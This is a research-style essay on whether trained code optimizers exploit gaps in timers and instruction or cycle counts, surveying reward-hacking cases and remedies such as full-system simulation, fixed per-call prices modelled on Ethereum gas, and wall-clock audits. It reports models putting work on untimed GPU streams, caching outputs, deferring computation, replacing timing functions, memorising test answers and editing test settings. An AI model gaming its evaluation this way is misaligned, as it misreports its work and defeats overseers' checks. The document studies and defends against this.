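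Threads also need extra instructions to divide the work and combine the results. Suppose this adds 10%, so that the eight-thread version executes 8.8 billion instructions and takes 1.1 seconds. It is still 7.3 times as fast as the original on an otherwise idle machine. But suppose eight requests arrive together at a server with eight cores. The one-thread version can run each request on its own core, and all eight finish after 8 seconds. The eight-thread version can handle the requests one after another, with all the cores working on each. The first finishes after 1.1 seconds and the last after 8.8. This reduces the average wait from 8 seconds to 4.95, but the server uses 10% more processor time for the same eight requests.

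## Whether a trained optimizer will use these gaps

A program can lower its count by handing work to a child process, having the kernel copy its data, or looking up answers in a table built beforehand. It doesn't follow that a trained model will write such programs. The argument that it will has five premises:

1. The model is able to write code that uses the gap.
2. Using the gap improves the model's score.
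3. The resulting program still passes the correctness tests.
4. No other check rejects it.
5. Training, or selection among several attempts, makes high-scoring code more common.

If all five premises hold, code that uses the gap should become more common as training goes on. This doesn't require the model to have any knowledge of the gap or any intent to exploit it. But any of the premises can fail in a particular training setup, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

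Most of the evidence comes from systems that reward short measured run times on GPUs, not low instruction or cycle counts. Timers have gaps too, because they start and stop at particular moments and may cover only part of the machine.

### What models write when a timer sets the reward

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write faster code for Nvidia GPUs. The tasks came from KernelBench, a set of 250 neural-network computations, each with a reference program. (A "kernel" here is a routine that runs on a GPU.) The reward was the reference program's running time divided by the new program's.

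Li and colleagues took unusual care to limit timing noise, giving each new program its own GPU and running it and the reference program in random order for 30 minutes. These precautions didn't address a gap in KernelBench's timer, which covered only the GPU's main stream. In the initial version, 82 of the model's 250 programs (32.8%) put work on extra streams, so the timer could stop before that work finished. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold, though the computation was no faster.

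Li and colleagues then made the timer wait for every stream and dealt with several other exploits. The final model's average speedup was 3.12, and the median was 1.42. If the earlier speedup of 18 was an ordinary average, and 168 of the programs already averaged 3.12, the other 82 must have averaged almost 50.

The extra streams are a clear case of uncounted work, since the GPU did the whole computation and the timer missed part of it.

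The same training produced three other exploits:

- Some programs stored their outputs and returned an old one whenever a new input had the same memory address. This resembles precomputation, since the work was over before the timed run began.
- Some returned an object that contained no result and did the computation only when the correctness check asked for it. The work then happened after the timer had stopped, the reverse of precomputation. Users on GitHub discovered this one.
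- Some made the problem smaller, for example by reducing the number of items to process. This is skipped work.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in a system that selects programs by speed. Researchers at NVIDIA had several AI agents work on each of 235 GPU computations in rounds, and each new round could build on any valid solution so far. The fastest valid program at the end became the benchmark's baseline for that computation. Automated checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, as attempts to game the score.

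| What the submission did | Number | Share of all submissions | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed at lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% | Skipped work |
| Replaced the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Tampering |
| Ran work on streams that the timer did not cover | 100 | 2.5% | Uncounted work on the GPU |
| Stored the output and reused it in timed runs | 67 | 1.6% | Uncounted work done before the timing |
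| Other | 29 | 0.7% | Mixed |

Streams and stored outputs, the two clear forms of uncounted work, account for 167 submissions, or about 4% of the total. The 14.5% figure is therefore a better measure of gaming in general than of the use of these gaps. It also includes only the gaming that the checks caught.

One of the stream cases could easily have been an accident, although Lin and colleagues call it a particularly sophisticated exploit. A CUDA graph is a recording of GPU operations that a program can replay with little overhead. PyTorch, the library in use, makes the recording on a separate stream, but the submission didn't launch its own GPU routine on that stream. The routine therefore ran once during the recording, which left the right answer in the output. The replays did nothing, so the timer would report a very short time.

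### Removing the reward for a gap

These results show that models can write such code, but not that the score caused them to. In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the effect of the score. They asked an agent based on GPT-5.1 to speed up large Python libraries such as pandas and NumPy. In the simplest version of their system, the agent submitted a change, received the measured time and tried again, up to five times. The system kept the fastest correct change.

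One study tested an agent on SWE-fficiency-Lite, a benchmark with 100 tasks. The benchmark's timing script repeats the same workload many times in one process. On 62 tasks, the agent's change achieved at least 95% of a human expert's speedup, but a detector flagged 18 of those changes as hacks. Fourteen of the 18 stored results or other state, so the first run did the work and later runs looked up the answer.

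Deng and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a script that timed only the first run. The number of flagged changes fell from 18 to 3, while unflagged changes that matched the expert rose from 44 to 46. The model, the tasks and the loop were the same, so the change in timing is the most likely cause of the drop. They ran each version only once, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

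GPT-5.1 also worked on these tasks in two ordinary coding tools, OpenHands and Codex, without the repeated timing feedback. The detector removed one expert-level change from the OpenHands results and none from the Codex results. This also suggests that the feedback encouraged stored results, but the evidence is weaker because the tools differ in other ways too.

Timing only the first run did not always help. The full PerfAgent system, which adds test results and a report on where the program spends its time, also times only the first run. With the model Kimi-K2, it matched the expert on 46 tasks, and the detector flagged 14 of those changes. Deng and colleagues do not break down the 14, so it is unclear what those changes exploited.

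Many of the flagged changes could be good engineering elsewhere. In one task, the script repeatedly rendered the same six tables, and the agent made pandas cache the rendered output. That cache could be useful on a website that shows the same table to thousands of visitors. In another task, the agent postponed rotating a matrix until the result was needed, so the timed script, which never used the result, skipped the rotation. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may flag legitimate shortcuts. The agent's prompt included an instruction not to tailor changes to the script's inputs, but it can be hard to tell whether a general-looking cache is tailored to them.

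### When honest improvements are available

A gap matters less if legitimate optimization earns a higher reward. In one KernelBench task, the reference program multiplied by a diagonal matrix as if it were a full one. The model trained in *CUDA-L1* scaled each row directly instead and got a 64-fold speedup, which few gaps could match.

The effect of selection depends on how common better algorithms are among the rewrites. Suppose that 2% of a model's correct rewrites move work out of the count, which lowers the count by 40%. Another 30% use a better algorithm, which lowers it by 90%, and no rewrite does both. If someone draws eight rewrites, as Shypula and colleagues did for PIE, and keeps the one with the lowest count, a rewrite that moves work can win only when none of the eight has the better algorithm. Such a rewrite wins about 1.2% of the time, so moving work out of the count is slightly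 rarer among the selected rewrites than the 2% among all samples.

Now suppose that the original program is already well optimized, so that only 1% of rewrites contain a better algorithm. Rewrites that move work then have the lowest count about 14% of the time, seven times their share of the samples. The model writes them no more often than before, so the increase comes entirely from keeping the rewrite with the lowest count.

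A rewrite can also combine a better algorithm with uncounted work, and it then beats one with only the better algorithm. If the two savings occur independently, the winner therefore contains uncounted work 5.6% of the time even when 30% of rewrites have a better algorithm. In that case, better algorithms reduce the advantage of uncounted work but don't remove it.

These percentages are invented, but they suggest that the risk grows as an optimizer improves. Early in training, slow programs leave plenty of room for real speedups. Once the model finds those reliably, its attempts at a problem differ less in their algorithms, and small differences in the proxy count can decide which attempt scores best.

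Another objection is that contest programs like those in PIE are small and have little data to move through the kernel. This limits how misleading the scores can get, but a model may still learn the habit. Li and colleagues trained with GRPO, a common method that compares several programs written for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight programs have a speedup of 1.00 and the eighth has 1.02, the eighth ends up about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, just as it would with a speedup of 10.

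Li and colleagues cap this value at 1.5, which reduces the influence of extreme results but still treats the two cases alike. Timer noise would usually hide a 2% difference, but a repeatable count shows it every time. The repeatability that makes a count attractive as a cost proxy therefore also makes small gaps easier for the optimizer to learn.

The reward formula affects how strongly training favors small savings. The formula that Feng and colleagues used gives a small bonus for a small saving, while a metric such as *COFFE*'s efficient@k would give full credit for a tiny saving if it brought the program's count below the reference's.

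### Code that the model rarely writes

Reinforcement learning can only make a model more likely to write code that it already produces at least occasionally. If a model never copies memory by writing it to a file and reading it back, training never rewards that trick, however much it would lower the count.

Training may reinforce the use of gaps even if few rewrites use them. Suppose that one rewrite in 1,000 uses a gap and that training draws eight rewrites for each of 10,000 prompts. About 80 prompts will have at least one such rewrite. When that rewrite scores best of the eight, training makes similar code a little more likely. With 1,024 attempts at one problem, the number Ramasubramanian and colleagues used in their comparison of training methods, the chance that at least one uses a gap is 64%.

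Some evidence suggests that deliberate exploits are rare in ordinary programming. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests but not a second. Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests and often much worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. More often, features worked individually but failed in combination. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores.

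These agents had to produce code that passed tests, not code that ran fast, so the result applies only loosely to trained code optimizers. An agent asked for the lowest possible instruction or cycle count has more reason to try unusual code.

### Tests and other checks

Most ways of using a gap should pass any correctness test, because they change only where or when the work is done and the program still computes the right answer. The main exception is reusing stored answers. Some programs in *CUDA-L1* cached outputs by memory address, and these should have failed because an old output is usually wrong for a new input. But the test accepted small numerical differences, and a few of them passed.

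*SpecBench* describes a more extreme example, in which an agent had to write a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" only looked up the input in this table and produced a program that printed the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

The same search had already produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept whatever scored best on the visible tests, so it chose the table of memorized answers over this compiler. Hidden tests expose memorized answers, but they don't expose a program that gets correct answers by running the work in a child process.

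Other checks can catch these programs if someone has anticipated the exploit. Li and colleagues found that prompt instructions were not enough to stop the use of extra streams, and they had to change the timer. SWE-fficiency's own detector was designed to find a different trick and missed results stored within a run. Deng and colleagues caught those by adding a language model as a judge, an idea taken from another benchmark. In *SOL-ExecBench*, the team running the agents added checks as new exploits appeared, and people still reviewed every program that might become a baseline.

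Human review works for a few hundred finalist programs, but it is much harder in a training run that scores millions, where a rewarded exploit may influence the model before anyone reads the code.

### Whether training makes it more common

Of these studies, only *CUDA-L1* changed a model's weights, and the updates made the model more likely to write high-scoring code. The system also put two earlier programs and their scores into each prompt, favoring fast ones, and asked the model to work out why one was faster. A program with a falsely high speedup could therefore become an example for later attempts.

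Even so, the 32.8% figure does not show how much the training contributed, because Li and colleagues do not report how often the model used extra streams before reinforcement learning. Using several streams is a standard GPU technique, and the model may already have done it often.

Zhao and colleagues' *SpecBench* cites a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Its appendix reprints an earlier study that follows agents through 100 steps of optimization without any training. That study tests Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on 43 GPU tasks from KernelBench and 10 algorithm problems from ALE-Bench.

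That study found "reward hacking" in 73.8% of the GPU optimizations and 46.8% of the algorithm problems, but its definition is very broad. For the GPU tasks, the agents' score was the speed of one routine on its own, and the hidden score was the training speed of a whole neural network that used the routine. An optimization counted as hacking if it improved the first score but not the second, or if the hidden evaluation failed.

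Honest work can meet that definition. If a routine takes up 1% of training time and an agent makes it twice as fast, training speeds up by only about 0.5%, which ordinary timing noise could hide. On the algorithm problems, the agents' score came from a few test cases and the hidden score came from the full set, so hacking there meant overfitting to known inputs. Neither percentage measures how often models used uncounted work.

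On the GPU tasks, the difference between the share of optimizations that improved the visible score and the share that improved the hidden score grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. This is consistent with real improvements coming early and later selection increasingly rewarding something else. But the difference would also grow somewhat if the agents made no progress, because the best of 100 noisy scores tends to be better than the best of 10.

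More training does not always lead a model toward exploits. In the comparison by Ramasubramanian and colleagues, models trained with two standard methods ended up copying the input program, which gives no speedup but is safe. A model that has settled into copying no longer produces the unusual code that training would need to reinforce.

### Anthropic's simulated machine

The closest direct case involves a cycle count. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a programming test that the AI company Anthropic used to hire performance engineers. More than 1,000 candidates took the test, which asked them to optimize a program for a simulated chip. Claude Opus 4.5 eventually matched the best human result within the two-hour limit, so Anthropic replaced the test and released the old one publicly in January 2026.

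The simulated chip can do several things in each cycle, such as arithmetic, loads and stores. A contestant writes Python code that builds a list of instruction bundles, and the simulator executes the list and counts the cycles. The released starting program takes 147,734 cycles, according to the exercise's documentation on Mintlify.

The cycle count doesn't include the time spent building the list, so the Python code could search for hours for a better order of instructions. But it can't compute the answers in advance, or do any other work that depends on the input values. According to the task rules on Mintlify, it receives only sizes, such as the height of a tree and the number of items to process, and not the data.

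In the simulator's code, which Mintlify reproduces, the cycle counter also does not advance for a bundle that contains only debug instructions. But these instructions only compare a value with the expected one and stop the program if the two differ. They store nothing, so an optimizer can't use them to do any of the program's work.

Anthropic (2026) reports a different kind of failure in a warning added to the exercise. On the first day after the release, no entry below 1,300 cycles was valid, because in every case a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. Anthropic does not give the number of entries.

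In its one detailed example, the simulator's code supports several processor cores, but this version of the exercise deliberately sets the number to one. A model finds the multicore support, divides the work among several cores and gets no speedup. It then changes the setting as if correcting a bug.

This is tampering, because the model changed the measuring tool. The change also opened a gap like those described in the previous section. In each step, the simulator runs one bundle on every active core and then adds a single cycle, so the cycle count leaves out the work of every additional core. The actions that led to this change resemble ordinary debugging, and a model could take them without planning to cheat.

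People used AI agents to attempt the exercise and chose which results to send in, but nobody was training a model on this score. Anthropic's best published result for a model was 1,363 cycles, so honest entries below the 1,300-cycle cutoff were presumably rare on the first day, and the invalid ones stood out. This is the same selection effect as in the example with eight rewrites.

Legitimate solutions later reached much lower cycle counts. The blog post *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* explains how. The obvious approach makes 512 scattered reads from memory, each taking eight load operations. At two loads per cycle, these reads alone need 2,048 cycles. But the program can load some values once and select among them, which replaces more than 280 of the scattered reads. The remaining 232 or so need at most 928 cycles.

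Opus 4.5 at first stopped at this apparent memory limit, as most people do. When Hume told it what count was possible, it found a legitimate way around the limit. Other models, also under pressure for a low count, edited the tests instead.

Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* describes a public leaderboard for the exercise, hosted by the investment firm Paradigm. It lists a result of 999 cycles by Claude Fable 5 from a single four-hour attempt, about 148 times as fast as the starting program. The leaderboard's rules address several of the weaknesses:

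- It runs each entry on nine sets of fresh random inputs and scores the highest count. A program tuned to particular inputs gains nothing from one lucky set.
- It runs the contestant's Python code only to produce the list of instructions. Trusted code then simulates the list, so the contestant's code has no chance to alter the count during scoring.
- It checks the list against a whitelist of instruction types before the simulation.
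- It rejects entries that exploit the test setup instead of optimizing the program.

The contest guards against tampering by scoring programs separately from building them. Contestants can still edit the tests on their own computers, but the leaderboard does not use those copies. The score still does not include the time spent building the list, so the same schedule would score the same whether it took four seconds or four hours to find. That is reasonable for a contest about the fastest finished program. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* says that the original tests are easy to cheat, but that a person reading the entries can easily spot those who did.

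### From timers to counts

None of these studies reports a model that lowered its score through a simulator's emulated system calls or through kernel work that a user-only count leaves out. The expectation that a trained optimizer would do so is inferred from how such models have behaved with timers and tests.

The inference has a good basis because the five premises do not depend on the type of measurement. A timer omits work on an extra GPU stream for much the same reason that a parent process's instruction count omits its child's work. The PerfAgent experiment also suggests that models respond to what a measurement leaves out, even when the gap comes from an innocent decision such as repeating a run to reduce noise.

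The argument is weakest on whether models would write the necessary code at all. Nearly all the common exploits in these studies are ordinary optimization techniques that happen to take advantage of a gap in the measurement. Programmers regularly cache results, use several streams, reduce precision or postpone a computation. A model has seen thousands of examples of each and would try them even if the measurement were perfect.

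By that standard, an optimizer is more likely to exploit some gaps in cost proxies than others. Building a table at compile time is a well-known technique in C++, as is building one when a module loads in Python. Splitting work among several processes is standard advice for slow Python programs, and it would sharply lower a count that covered only the parent process. Requesting fresh zeroed memory instead of clearing an old array is also common. A model could find any of these by accident while trying to write faster code.

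Copying a block of memory through a temporary file would be harder for a model to discover. It makes a program slower on almost any real machine, so few programmers would have written it as an optimization, and a model would have few examples to imitate. It also takes several coordinated steps before the count falls at all. A model would probably have to learn how gem5's syscall-emulation mode works, or try a very large number of programs, to find that this lowers the simulated time.

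## Ways to charge for the missing work

The most direct solution is to count the missing work. Groups that leave out the kernel usually do so to get repeatable scores. CodSpeed, for example, records system call time but excludes it from the score. These groups assume that a count that includes the kernel can't be repeatable.

### Repeatability against completeness

A count can include the kernel's work and still be repeatable, if everything that influences it repeats. On a real machine, the kernel's path through its own code depends on when interrupts arrive, which memory pages are free and what other programs are doing. A simulator can hold all of this fixed. Alameldeen and Wood, in *Variability in Architectural Simulations of Multi-threaded Workloads*, ran a database on a simulated 16-processor machine with an unmodified commercial operating system, Solaris 8. Each time they started from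 the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the machine's whole state, the simulation followed the same path, including inside the kernel.

The claim is partly true on real hardware. For the empty C program described earlier, perf reported a variation of 0.18% with the kernel included. That figure is the uncertainty in the average of 100 runs, so single runs vary ten times as much, by about 1.8%, or 11,600 of the program's 646,399 instructions. The kernel executes most of this program's instructions, so the percentage is probably lower for programs that execute more instructions of their own.

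Excluding the kernel doesn't make a hardware count exact either. In *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations*, Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2013) ran a test program with a known number of instructions ten times on each of several Intel and AMD machines. On all of them, hardware interrupts and page faults increased the user-only count, generally by one instruction each, probably because the instruction that returns from the kernel to the program partly finishes in user space. On two ARM processors, the Cortex-A8 and A9, the counters could not exclude the kernel at all, and Weaver and colleagues found none of the available counts deterministic.

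A repeatable count can still mislead. When Alameldeen and Wood raised the simulated memory's delay from 81 to 84 nanoseconds, a database workload ran 7% faster, because the change in timing led Solaris to schedule threads differently. In another experiment, they compared two cache designs using 20 runs of each. Had they judged by one random run of each, they would have had a 31% chance of choosing the worse design.

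Rewriting a program also changes its timing, so it can get a better score through lucky scheduling, and rerunning the simulation would repeat the same schedule. Alameldeen and Wood addressed this by adding a random delay of 0 to 4 nanoseconds to certain memory accesses and averaging several runs. The average is repeatable if every program gets the same set of random seeds. The problem should be much smaller for single-threaded programs like those in PIE, which give the kernel few scheduling choices.

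The four main remedies compare as follows.

| Remedy | What it charges for | What it still misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-system simulation | Kernel work, and other processes on the simulated machine | Precomputation, GPUs, disk writes after the run ends | Much more computation |
| Counting user and kernel instructions together | Kernel work during the program's own calls and page faults | Precomputation, kernel worker threads, and other processes unless the counter follows them | Some variation between runs |
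| A fixed price per system call | Every call on the price list | Precomputation, other processes, and any real cost above the price | Setting and revising the prices |
| Forbidding calls, child processes and large tables | Nothing, because it blocks the work instead | Work done through the calls that remain | Rejecting some good programs |

### Full-system simulation

Lowe-Power, in the course notes *More complex config for gem5 v25.1*, recommends full-system mode to anyone unsure whether syscall-emulation mode is safe for their purpose, but warns that loading the kernel can take about an hour. PIE needed 42.8 million simulations, so spending an hour loading the kernel for each one would take about 4,900 processor-years.

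Nguyen's *Tutorial* describes a quicker way to boot the simulated machine, in which the host's processor runs the machine's code directly until Linux has started. gem5 then resets its statistics and switches to a detailed processor model for the benchmark. Two such boots may leave the machine in slightly different states, so every program should start from the same saved checkpoint instead of booting again.

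Each run would still be slow. In *Toward Reproducible and Standardized Computer Architecture Simulation with gem5* (Pai, Patel and colleagues, 2025), simulating 0.18 seconds of one small x86 benchmark took 1,290 seconds, a rate of about 384,000 instructions per second. At that speed, the 527,000 kernel instructions of the empty C program would take 1.4 seconds. A more detailed processor model would be slower, by a factor of six to eight in Alameldeen and Wood's simulator. If restoring the checkpoint and starting a program took 20 seconds in all, PIE's simulations would need an extra 27 processor-years, or ten days on 1,000 processors. That would be expensive but possible for a large laboratory, which could save money by using full-system mode only for the best programs.

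The boot configuration also affects the count. Pai and colleagues ran the same benchmarks with and without systemd, the program that starts Linux's background services, and the number of instructions in the measured part changed by 0.2% to 1.3%. Laboratories that want matching scores therefore need the same disk image and checkpoint as well as the same simulator.

Full-system mode can introduce a new risk of tampering. Programs on the simulated machine can send commands to gem5 that mark the start and end of the measured part, and Pai and colleagues added a driver that lets programs do this without administrator rights. If the benchmark resets its statistics on such a command, a rewritten program could send it just before finishing, so that its earlier work isn't counted. A benchmark for trained optimizers should accept these commands only from its own harness.

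### Counting user and kernel instructions together

On real hardware, including the kernel in the count requires only a changed setting and permission to observe the kernel, and it reduces precision modestly. If single counts vary by 1.8%, the ratio of two counts varies by about 2.5%. In the Hyperfine test by Shypula and colleagues, the ratio of running times for identical programs varied by 36%. Matching the precision of one comparison of combined counts would therefore require averaging about 200 such timing comparisons. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different programs and machines. PIE's 10% threshold is about four times the variation in the ratio of combined counts.

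Developers who need to detect changes of a fraction of a percent can record the user-space and kernel counts separately. The user-space count stays precise, and a large rise in the kernel count shows that work has moved into the kernel.

Combined counting doesn't fix underpriced work, so it still understated the cost of mapping fresh memory in the earlier example.

### Fixed prices and the attacks on Ethereum

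A fixed charge for each system call would be exactly repeatable. The best evidence on how well such charges work comes from Ethereum, a network of computers that maintain a shared ledger and run small programs called smart contracts. Every computer has to calculate the same fee for a contract, so the fee can't depend on measured time. Each instruction has a fixed price in units called gas. An addition costs 3 gas and a multiplication 5, and instructions that read from disk have prices too. Each block, or batch of transactions, has a gas limit.

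In September 2016, an attacker filled blocks with the instruction EXTCODESIZE, which looks up the size of another contract's code. It cost 20 gas but could require a read from disk. Buterin (2016) reports in *Transaction spam attack* that the blocks needed about 50,000 disk fetches and took up to 20 to 60 seconds to check. The network produced blocks two to three times more slowly during the attack. Soon afterwards, another attack used an instruction that deletes a contract and sends its money to a chosen address. This instruction was free even when it created a new account to receive the money, so the attacker could fill the memory of the network's computers very cheaply.

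Ethereum responded by raising its prices. Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, lists the changes, which include these:

| Instruction | What it does | Old price (gas) | New price (gas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXTCODESIZE | Looks up the size of another contract's code | 20 | 700 |
| BALANCE | Looks up an account's balance | 20 | 400 |
| SLOAD | Reads the contract's stored data | 50 | 200 |
| CALL | Runs another contract | 40 | 700 |
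| SELFDESTRUCT | Deletes the contract | 0 | 5,000 |

At the new price, 50,000 uses of EXTCODESIZE cost 35 million gas instead of 1 million. That would fill more than six blocks at the proposal's recommended limit of 5.5 million gas.

Perez and Livshits, in *Broken Metre*, later used an automated search to look for programs that were still too cheap. It worked as follows:

1. Generate random programs, favoring instructions that had taken a long time per unit of gas in past transactions.
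2. Run each program and divide the gas it used by the time it took.
3. Favor the programs with the lowest results, combine parts of them and replace some instructions at random.
4. Repeat with the new programs.

An ordinary transaction on the same machine used about 20 million gas per second. The search's early programs used 1.25 million, and by generation 243 its programs used only 107,000, a rate at which 9.9 million gas lasted 93 seconds. Perez and Livshits estimated that it would cost an attacker about 74 cents per block to stop ordinary computers from keeping up with the network. The search's programs used BALANCE heavily, even though EIP-150 had raised its gas price 20-fold.

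How long a lookup takes depends on where the data is. Large contracts ran 24 to 33 times as fast when the operating system still had the data in memory as when it had to read from disk. Any single price for a lookup is therefore too high in one case or too low in the other.

Later changes to Ethereum dealt with this more directly. *Dodging a bullet* (Swende and Szilagyi, 2021) describes a plan to charge a penalty for each lookup that found no data. An attacker could avoid most of the penalty by making the lookup inside a nested call with too little gas to pay it. The call would fail, but only after the computer had done the lookup. The developers dropped the plan and instead made the first access to an item in each transaction expensive. *EIP-2929* (Ethereum Improvement Proposals) charges 2,600 gas for the first lookup of an account in a transaction and 100 for each later one.

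In a test with 25 million gas, this price change cut the time of an attack from 14.3 seconds to about 3.1. A better data structure for lookups cut it to 1.5 seconds at the old prices, and the two together cut it to about 0.3. Swende and Szilagyi's figures show that software improvements can change the time an operation takes as much as a new price list changes its gas charge.

Ethereum's developers are still adjusting how much gas operations cost. Silva concluded in *EVM resources and gas costs* (2025) that ordinary computation could cost less but some built-in routines should cost more. In *Compute operations to reprice in EIP-7904* (2026), Silva used repeated timings from January 2026 to choose which operations should cost more.

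### Setting prices for system calls

The charge for a system call has to depend on how much work the call does. Suppose every call is charged a flat 1,000 cycles. Copying a megabyte through a temporary file, as in the earlier gem5 example, then counts as 2,000 cycles, while a direct copy counts as at least 32,768. If each call is also charged one cycle for every 32 bytes it moves, copying through the file counts as 67,536 cycles, about twice as many as the direct copy, so an optimizer gains nothing by using it.

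Failed system calls need a charge too, because the kernel has to search for a file name whether or not the file exists, and a program that uses file names as an index gets information from either result. The charge for new memory should apply when the program first touches each page, because the kernel does most of the work then. A call with no agreed charge should stop the program, as calls without handlers already do in gem5.

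A benchmark's developers should also test their charges by searching for the worst case, since a list that is right on average can still charge far too little for one call. *Broken Metre* shows how to do this. Before training a model on the charges, the developers could run a similar search for programs that use a lot of resources but get a low score.

The Ethereum results probably overstate the danger for code optimization. The search for attack programs could use any program that wasted time, while an optimizer's program has to produce the right answer, so the 180-fold gap between ordinary and attack programs is not an estimate of how far a model could lower its score. A benchmark's developers can change how much an operation counts toward the score without persuading a whole network to upgrade, but they then have to rescore old programs before comparing them with new ones.

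### Forbidding the work

A benchmark can avoid measuring some kinds of work by forbidding them. A sandbox can block child processes, extra threads, network access and most system calls. The public leaderboard for Anthropic's exercise allows only instruction types on a whitelist. Contest limits on source size and compilation time also restrict large tables, although a short program can still make the compiler build one.

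Prohibitions add little overhead and are repeatable, and they suit small tasks that only read input and print an answer. But even these programs need `read`, `write` and some way to get memory. A filter on system calls also can't block page faults, because they don't require a call.

A quota can limit the work that remains, for instance by allowing a rewrite no more system calls, transferred bytes or newly touched pages than the original program. This would reject program B from the first example, which has the kernel fetch records repeatedly. It would also reject some real improvements. For example, a program that touches only a few pages per round can benefit from mapping fresh memory, but doing so causes more page faults.

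Perez and Livshits discuss a related proposal to penalize Ethereum contracts that use one instruction far more often than past contracts did. They doubt it would stop an attacker who knew the rule and planned around it. A trained optimizer could similarly learn to stay just under a quota.

Banning threads and child processes is more restrictive because it rules out all parallel programs. If users care about delay, counting the work of the whole control group is better than a ban, because the optimizer can still use several cores.

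### Wall-clock time as an audit

Benchmark designers can keep an incomplete proxy and check some of its results with a different measurement. The simplest check is to time the old and new programs on a real machine and flag any rewrite whose proxy speedup is much larger than its measured speedup. Timing noise matters less here than in training because designers check fewer programs and can repeat each comparison.

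Suppose the proxy reports a 1.5-fold speedup for a rewrite that is really no faster. The audit has to tell an average ratio of 1.0 from one of 1.5, and a single comparison has a standard deviation of 0.36, as in the Hyperfine test. If the audit may miss 5% of such false gains and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones, the number of comparisons is

n = ((1.645 + 1.645) × 0.36 ÷ (1.5 − 1.0))² ≈ 5.6

so six are enough, with the dividing line at 1.25. The number rises quickly for smaller false gains:

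| False speedup reported by the proxy | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 36 |
| 1.1 | 141 |
| 1.02 | About 3,500 |

An audit like this can catch large errors but not small ones. Training can reward a 2% advantage as strongly as a large one (see the previous section), so a model could learn a habit that the audit would almost never detect.

The calculation assumes unbiased measurements, but the identical programs in the Hyperfine test had an average ratio of 1.12, not 1.00. With the dividing line still at 1.25, six comparisons would miss 19% of the false gains instead of about 5%. An auditor can correct for this by timing the original program against a copy of itself. If the bias and the noise both grow in proportion to the true speedup, the right dividing line is about 1.34, and the audit needs seven comparisons.

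It also assumes that the comparisons are independent and that their average roughly follows a normal distribution. The figure of 0.36 describes the spread across 500 different pairs of programs, not repeated comparisons of one pair. If part of that spread comes from a factor that stays the same between repeats, such as how a program is laid out in memory, averaging repeats won't remove it. Spreading the comparisons over several machines and times of day is safer.

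The audit may also flag real improvements to very short programs, because start-up can take up much of their running time. Suppose a program takes 1 millisecond, half of it for start-up, and a rewrite makes the other half 1.5 times as fast. The measured speedup is only 1.2. Larger inputs would reduce the share of time spent on start-up.

A flag shows only that the two measurements disagree. The cause could be uncounted work, cache misses that take more time than an instruction count reflects, or a difference between the simulated and real processors. The next step is to look at the program's system calls, page faults and child processes.

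An audit that compares the proxy with clock time would miss some uncounted work. If the compiler builds a table in advance, the measured run improves on both measures. Splitting the work among several threads can also improve both if the proxy counts only the main thread. The audit should therefore also record compilation time and the processor time of the whole control group (cgroup).

Auditing a random sample can reveal a common problem with little work. If 2% of the winning programs contain a false 1.5-fold gain and the audit detects 95% of those it checks, a sample of 150 programs has a 94% chance of catching at least one. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, however, the audit would also flag about seven programs without a false gain, so someone has to examine the flagged ones.

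### When the audit becomes part of the reward

The model is not trained to pass the audit if the results go only to people. But if a flag lowers the reward, the audit becomes part of the score, and training also favors programs that avoid flags.

A penalty can still work against large false gains. Suppose the reward is the natural logarithm of the speedup, so a false 1.5-fold gain adds 0.41. If the audit checks 10% of programs and catches 95% of the false gains among them, a penalty above 4.3 outweighs the extra reward on average. A program with no false gain, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when checked, would lose only about 0.02 on average.

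Smaller false gains are more likely to go undetected. With seven comparisons and the same false-alarm rate, a program with a false 1.1-fold gain would pass about 84% of the time. This matters even if the model has no information about the threshold, because programs that stay below it keep more of their reward.

Timing also makes the reward noisy again. When several attempts bring no real speedup, one may still pass because of a lucky measurement, and training then makes similar programs more likely. Repeated runs can reward a program for saving answers in one run and reusing them in later ones, as PerfAgent's repeated timing did. Starting each run in a new process with a clean file system would prevent this reuse.

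A model trained on both measurements can gain the most by doing work that neither one counts, such as precomputation. Once the clock is part of the reward, agreement between the proxy and the clock is also weaker evidence of a real speedup. A laboratory can keep an independent check by running full-system simulations on a random sample of programs and leaving the results out of the reward. If it uses those results to choose between trained models, it also selects on that check, though far less strongly than if it scored every program that way.
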